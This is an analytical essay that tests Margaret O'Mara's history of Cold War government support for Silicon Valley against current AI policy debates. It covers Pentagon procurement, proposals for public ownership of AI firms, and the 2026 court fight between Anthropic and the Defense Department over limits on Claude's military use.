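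In "Big Tech, But Bigger," an essay for Project Syndicate, O'Mara (2024) compared the AI boom with the arrival of the commercial internet. She begins in November 1991, when Time magazine published a gloomy special issue on California's weak economy, political quarrels, fires and earthquakes. The internet soon ended the technology industry's slump, and AI seemed to be lifting it out of another. But she argues that the internet fundamentally disrupted the industry, whereas she expects AI to make its biggest companies stronger than ever.

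This observation, which is about competition rather than defense, is O'Mara's most useful one for applying the precedent to AI. Fairchild was only five years old when it received Apollo's order for chips. If AI favors companies that are already large, a big government order today could go to a firm with plenty of money and customers, and would help it far less than an early customer helped Fairchild. One could infer from O'Mara's comparison that government should set aside some of its AI purchases for younger companies, or enforce antitrust law more strictly while it buys, but she is not on record as proposing either for AI.

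### Tech leaders in Washington

Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, reporters have mostly asked O'Mara about the political power of technology executives. She lectured on the subject at the Munk School of Global Affairs in Toronto in March 2025. According to an attendee's blog post, *U.S. Politics and Big Tech Power* (2025), she argued that the industry was built on government support and criticizes government intervention except when the industry benefits. Her examples included the 2023 rescue of Silicon Valley Bank and donations of $1 million or more from technology leaders to presidential inauguration committees. The post is only a rough record of the lecture, since it dates the Pentagon's invention of the internet to the 1940s and 1950s, before the ARPANET existed. It mentions no proposal for AI.

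The Los Angeles Times column from the same month was about Elon Musk, who was then cutting federal agencies on Trump's behalf. O'Mara thought the effort reflected a common belief in the Valley that government is wasteful because it faces no market pressure, and that the smart people all go into business. The columnist went further than O'Mara in describing how much the Valley depended on government, writing that all its brainpower would have come to nothing without federal help. O'Mara's evidence does not prove that claim, but readers who know her work only through the press may think it is her conclusion.

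She spoke about defense work again in August 2025, for a New York Times report by Sheera Frenkel that is also available in San Jose Inside as *The Militarization of Silicon Valley*. Two months earlier, the Army had sworn in four current and former executives of Meta, OpenAI and the data company Palantir as lieutenant colonels to advise it on new technology. Venture capital investment in defense-related companies rose 33 percent in 2024, to $31 billion. Some engineers feared that once they had built autonomous drones and AI weapons for the military, they would have little control over how those weapons were used.

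Frenkel describes all this as in many ways a return to the Valley's roots. In her one quoted comment, O'Mara says the companies are "hyper competitive" and that in their drive to get into defense "there isn't a lot of pausing to think." She had made the same complaint about Microsoft and Google two years before. Her comment could support slower contracting or firmer limits on military AI, but in it she does not call for either or oppose defense work as such.

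In her latest comment on the industry, O'Mara told the news site Axios in October 2026 that the public's relationship with technology had soured quickly, according to ETC Journal's *Briefing 10/14/26* (2026). Her comment was prompted by a group of new films about technology founders, including one in which Andrew Garfield plays OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

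## How do others use the precedent in AI policy, and does it fit?

Other writers draw firmer conclusions from the Valley's Cold War history than O'Mara does, mostly without citing her. Executives at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies, want technology firms to return to defense work. Some of their critics think the same history shows a need for more public planning and ownership. Others take the history as a warning that technology firms will serve the government only while the work pays well.

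### A return to defense work

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that the software industry should rebuild its relationship with government and develop AI for the country's most urgent needs. In their account, the state once pursued breakthroughs such as the atomic bomb and the internet but has since left such work to private companies, which preferred online shopping and video sharing. They argue on moral grounds that the Valley's engineers have an "affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation." A critic in Liberties ("Our Straussian Techocracy") reads the book as a call to return to the ethos of the Cold War, when, as Karp and Zamiska put it, such work was "a natural extension of the national project."

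O'Mara's history gives little support to the idea that engineers owe their country service. The early chip companies worked for the military because it was a good customer. The obligation may still exist, but it needs a different argument. The atomic bomb is also an awkward example, because the government ran that project itself, while O'Mara credits the Valley's growth to money that contractors and universities competed for.

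Sankar (2025), Palantir's chief technology officer, makes a more practical case in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, which includes the whole of "The Defense Reformation," a manifesto of 18 theses he had published the previous October. It does not mention O'Mara. Sankar recalls that during the Cold War Chrysler made cars and missiles, and the cereal company General Mills made guidance systems. By his figures, specialist defense firms received 6 percent of the money for major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86 percent now. He blames monopsony, a market with only one buyer, and argues that the Pentagon's detailed requirements and its habit of reimbursing costs plus a profit drove commercial companies away.

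Sankar wants parts of the military to compete with one another as buyers, as the Army, Navy and Air Force did when they developed long-range missiles. He also wants the Pentagon to buy more commercial products. These proposals are consistent with O'Mara's view of how the government should spend money, and the Air Force study of open competitions gives them some support.

His history of the chip is less careful. He writes that the government was the first customer for semiconductors but not, in the end, the most important one, and the sales figures support this. But his example is Intel, whose co-founder Robert Noyce, he writes, saw military buyers as "just a pit stop." Noyce helped start Intel in 1968, when the federal share of chip purchases had already fallen to 37 percent. Fairchild was the company that needed military buyers, and Intel entered a market that federal orders had helped to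 create.

Palantir would gain from Sankar's reforms. The journalist Bernice Yeung reported in July 2026 that the company had received at least $1.4 billion from the Defense Department since 2008. Her article, *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses O'Mara's *The Code* to trace how Silicon Valley and Washington became political allies.

### Planning and public ownership

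The historian Susannah Glickman (2025) thinks Sankar is wrong to credit the defense industry's success to founders such as Jack Northrop and Howard Hughes. In *The War Over Defense Tech*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, she credits government planning, relying on Lécuyer and other scholars without naming O'Mara. During the Second World War, a federal corporation built about 30 percent of the factory capacity that mobilization required. From 1963, according to Lécuyer, military projects had to use microelectronics to receive funding. When Japanese competition threatened American chip makers in the 1980s, the Reagan administration gave them tax incentives and relief from antitrust law, and pressed Japan to open a fifth of its market to foreign chips.

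Glickman describes a more forceful government than O'Mara's sandbox comparison suggests. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a rule that military systems must contain chips still leaves companies to compete over who makes them. But the rule also guaranteed demand for one technology, so the government did much more than let engineers build what they liked.

Glickman mainly argues that firms like Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril call for rebuilding American industry while supporting an administration that is dismantling the means to do it. She cites cuts to public research, to the Pentagon's testing of weapons, and to research centers created by the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip manufacturing. She also doubts that companies funded by venture capital can build durable hardware, because their investors want fast growth. American drones performed poorly in Ukraine,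 and a Pentagon program that promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 reportedly delivered only hundreds at first.

Those failures involved drones, so they are little evidence about AI models. A company's silence about research cuts also doesn't make it responsible for them. Glickman's stronger point is that the defense tech firms celebrate a period in which the government paid for most of the country's basic research. A company that cites that period as a model has reason to defend public research today.

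*The Big AI State* (January 2026), Brian J. Chen's policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, however, describes a U.S. government heavily involved in the AI industry. To speed up data center construction, President Trump ordered agencies to exempt more projects from environmental review, lease out federal land, and offer loans, grants and tax incentives. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centers. By one estimate, exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the government $19 billion in 2025. Another order directs federal lenders to help finance data centers abroad that use American technology, so that other countries do not buy from China.

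The government has also taken stakes in companies that supply chips or the minerals used in advanced technology. Chen lists five such deals from 2025.

| Company | Business | Federal support | What the government received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Chips | $8.9 billion | 9.9 percent of the company |
| Vulcan Elements | Processing rare earths | $670 million | $50 million in shares and the right to buy more at a set price |
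| MP Materials | Rare earth minerals | $400 million | 15 percent of the company |
| Lithium Americas | Lithium | $182 million in postponed debt payments | 5 percent of the company |
| ReElement Technologies | Recycling and refining minerals | $80 million | The right to buy shares at a set price |

The Intel money came from CHIPS Act funds, so the deal turned a subsidy into a purchase of shares. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Trump also signed an order in 2026 asking companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new AI models before release.

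Chen objects that the public carries much of the risk of the AI boom and has little say in it. For example, the government took no board seats at Intel. He would keep public ownership but add board seats, vetoes and representation for workers, and he raises the possibility of running whole sectors as public utilities.

Chen does not argue from the Cold War, and the precedent gives public ownership little direct support, because the government mostly paid for research and bought products in the Valley. The wartime factories Glickman describes are a closer model. But O'Mara's history contains an example of Chen's complaint. Under the 1958 investment program, the government could lend most of the money, yet it got back only its loan and interest when the start-ups did well. A share in the companies would have paid for some of the failed loans.

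The deal with MP Materials comes closest to what the military did for chips. Besides buying shares, the Pentagon agreed to purchase the output of a new magnet factory for ten years at double the market price. It had paid about the same premium for semiconductor devices in the later 1950s. Five days after the magnet deal, the company gained a commercial customer when Apple committed to buy $500 million of its rare earth magnets. But the chip was a new product whose price fell steeply as makers gained practice, while magnets are an established product that the United States mostly imports. Ten years of high prices may secure the supply of magnets without making them much cheaper.

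### The customer's money

In a 2026 essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune, Sharon Weinberger draws a less flattering lesson from the Valley's origins. "Silicon Valley's values haven't changed, just its customers," she writes. In her account, the companies left defense because consumers, and later China, offered bigger markets. The investor Marc Andreessen said in 2013 that Beijing "should be another Silicon Valley." China then shut out many American technology companies, and Andreessen's firm now has a division that invests in weapons. Even Karp said in 2024 that the Valley had changed partly because "people realized you're not going to make any money in China."

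Karp's remark weakens his own appeal to duty. If Weinberger is right, companies will help the government when it pays enough and stop when another market pays better. This explains the behavior of executives better than that of employees, some of whom opposed military contracts that would have made their companies money. It also means that the size of the government's business matters a great deal, and that seems to be the biggest difference between the present and the Cold War.

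In 1962 the federal government bought every chip that American companies sold. Today it is a small customer for AI. Yeung found that nine AI companies together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for work with the Pentagon in the last fiscal year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*

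The two figures are not strictly comparable. Companies may collect the money the Pentagon has earmarked over several years, whereas revenue is money already earned. The contracts also allow the Pentagon to spend much more than $5.8 billion. And the figures cover different periods, which matters a great deal for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, as the government's fiscal year was ending. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $5.6 billion, close to the Pentagon total for all nine companies.

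A comparison with private investment avoids the problem of timing. The largest technology companies invested about $342 billion in AI and data centers in 2025, according to Chen. The Pentagon's $5.8 billion is less than 2 percent of that. Lauren Dailey, who worked on contracts in the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" there. Sankar writes that "the 1960s are gone" and agrees that private research now far exceeds the government's.

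Two former directors of that office, Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, nevertheless think the old approach still works. "All the Pentagon needs to do is be a great customer," they write in a passage Glickman quotes, and venture capitalists will do the rest. Their advice makes sense for products with no commercial market yet, such as a drone built to survive jamming. But general AI models already have large commercial markets, so a military order cannot provide an early market for them as Apollo's did for Fairchild's chips.

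Investors prefer work whose profits they can keep, so however much capital they have, they have less reason to pay for research whose results spread to everyone. Fieldhouse and Mertens found high returns to public nondefense research over decades in which private research was also growing, and federal grants train people whom every company can hire. Glickman adds that technology companies cannot easily replace government as a neutral tester and setter of standards. The precedent therefore fits funding for universities and public laboratories better than it fits government purchases of AI, which are what defense tech executives mostly ask for.

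### Who wins the contracts

O'Mara stresses that Cold War money was decentralized and competitive. The Pentagon has moved in that direction, judging by the number of awards. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened what is now the Defense Innovation Unit, where Dailey, Shah and Kirchhoff worked. It relied on "other transactions," a type of agreement that NASA first used in the 1950s and that is free of most contracting rules. The Pentagon describes a problem, and companies pitch solutions in short papers, slides and video demonstrations.

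In roughly its first three years, the office awarded 104 contracts worth $354 million, an average of about $3.4 million. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the whole department made about 1,700 awards through other transactions in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. A small company can enter this system far more easily than the traditional one.

Competition is harder to maintain after the first award. The law that requires competition for federal contracts does not cover the agreements known as "other transactions." Since Congress changed the rules in its 2016 defense bill, a company with a successful prototype can move straight to production without competing again. It is unclear how far a losing company can challenge that decision in court. Cold War buyers, by contrast, made chip companies share their designs with a second supplier. Frank Kendall, who oversaw Pentagon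 purchasing under President Obama, encouraged some of these agreements but told Yeung that they carry a "risk of corruption."

Wealthy founders also have an advantage. Palmer Luckey, who started Anduril after selling an earlier company to Facebook for $2 billion, said in 2024 that every defense company founded by a billionaire had succeeded, and that he hated living in a country where that was true. The five largest traditional contractors still receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money.

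Public records cannot show whether today's awards are as widely dispersed as those of the Cold War. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many other transaction agreements it had or what they were worth, and federal auditors found its data still poor in September 2025. The Cold War system should not be idealized, since established electronics companies received most of the research contracts.

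Few companies supply the most capable AI models. In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements to use AI on its classified networks with companies including Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and a much younger firm, Reflection AI. Reflection's investors include a fund in which the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, which Yeung considers a possible conflict of interest. The agreements give the Pentagon several suppliers, but few of them need an early customer.

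### Who decides how the military uses AI

A missile maker could use the chips it bought without Fairchild's permission, but an AI company can write limits on use into its contract. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can also change or withdraw the product later. Sankar dismisses the fear that suppliers might switch off their products in wartime, arguing that contracts can give the government whatever protection it wants, but in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on contract terms.

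Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. This chronology comes from the later appeals court opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

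Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation," according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Lin distinguished between choosing a supplier and punishing one. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude, but not to order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

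On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its systems. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In early December the request still appeared to be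 pending.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because elected governments and the law normally decide what a military may do, and commanders cannot plan operations that a supplier might veto. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. When Google gave up Project Maven, the Pentagon continued the work with other companies. Companies could also refuse military work during the Cold War. Fairchild, for example, could limit its military research and still sell chips for Apollo.

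Weinberger thinks the dispute is about control, since Anthropic was willing to work for the Pentagon and has often warned about China. The dispute is still hard to reconcile with her view that companies follow their customers, because Anthropic gave up a customer to keep two restrictions. It could afford to do so because it had so much commercial revenue. A start-up that depended on military orders would have found it much harder to refuse.

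A government that penalizes refusal may discourage other companies from taking defense contracts. That has not happened so far, since Google, OpenAI and others signed agreements within months of the dispute. OpenAI has said that the military will not use its technology for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, uses close to those Anthropic prohibited.

Having several AI suppliers protects the Pentagon somewhat as the second-source rule did, but less completely. Under that rule, a second chip maker produced an identical part that fitted the same missile. If the military switches to another AI company, it gets a different model, so it has to repeat its testing and retrain the people who use it.
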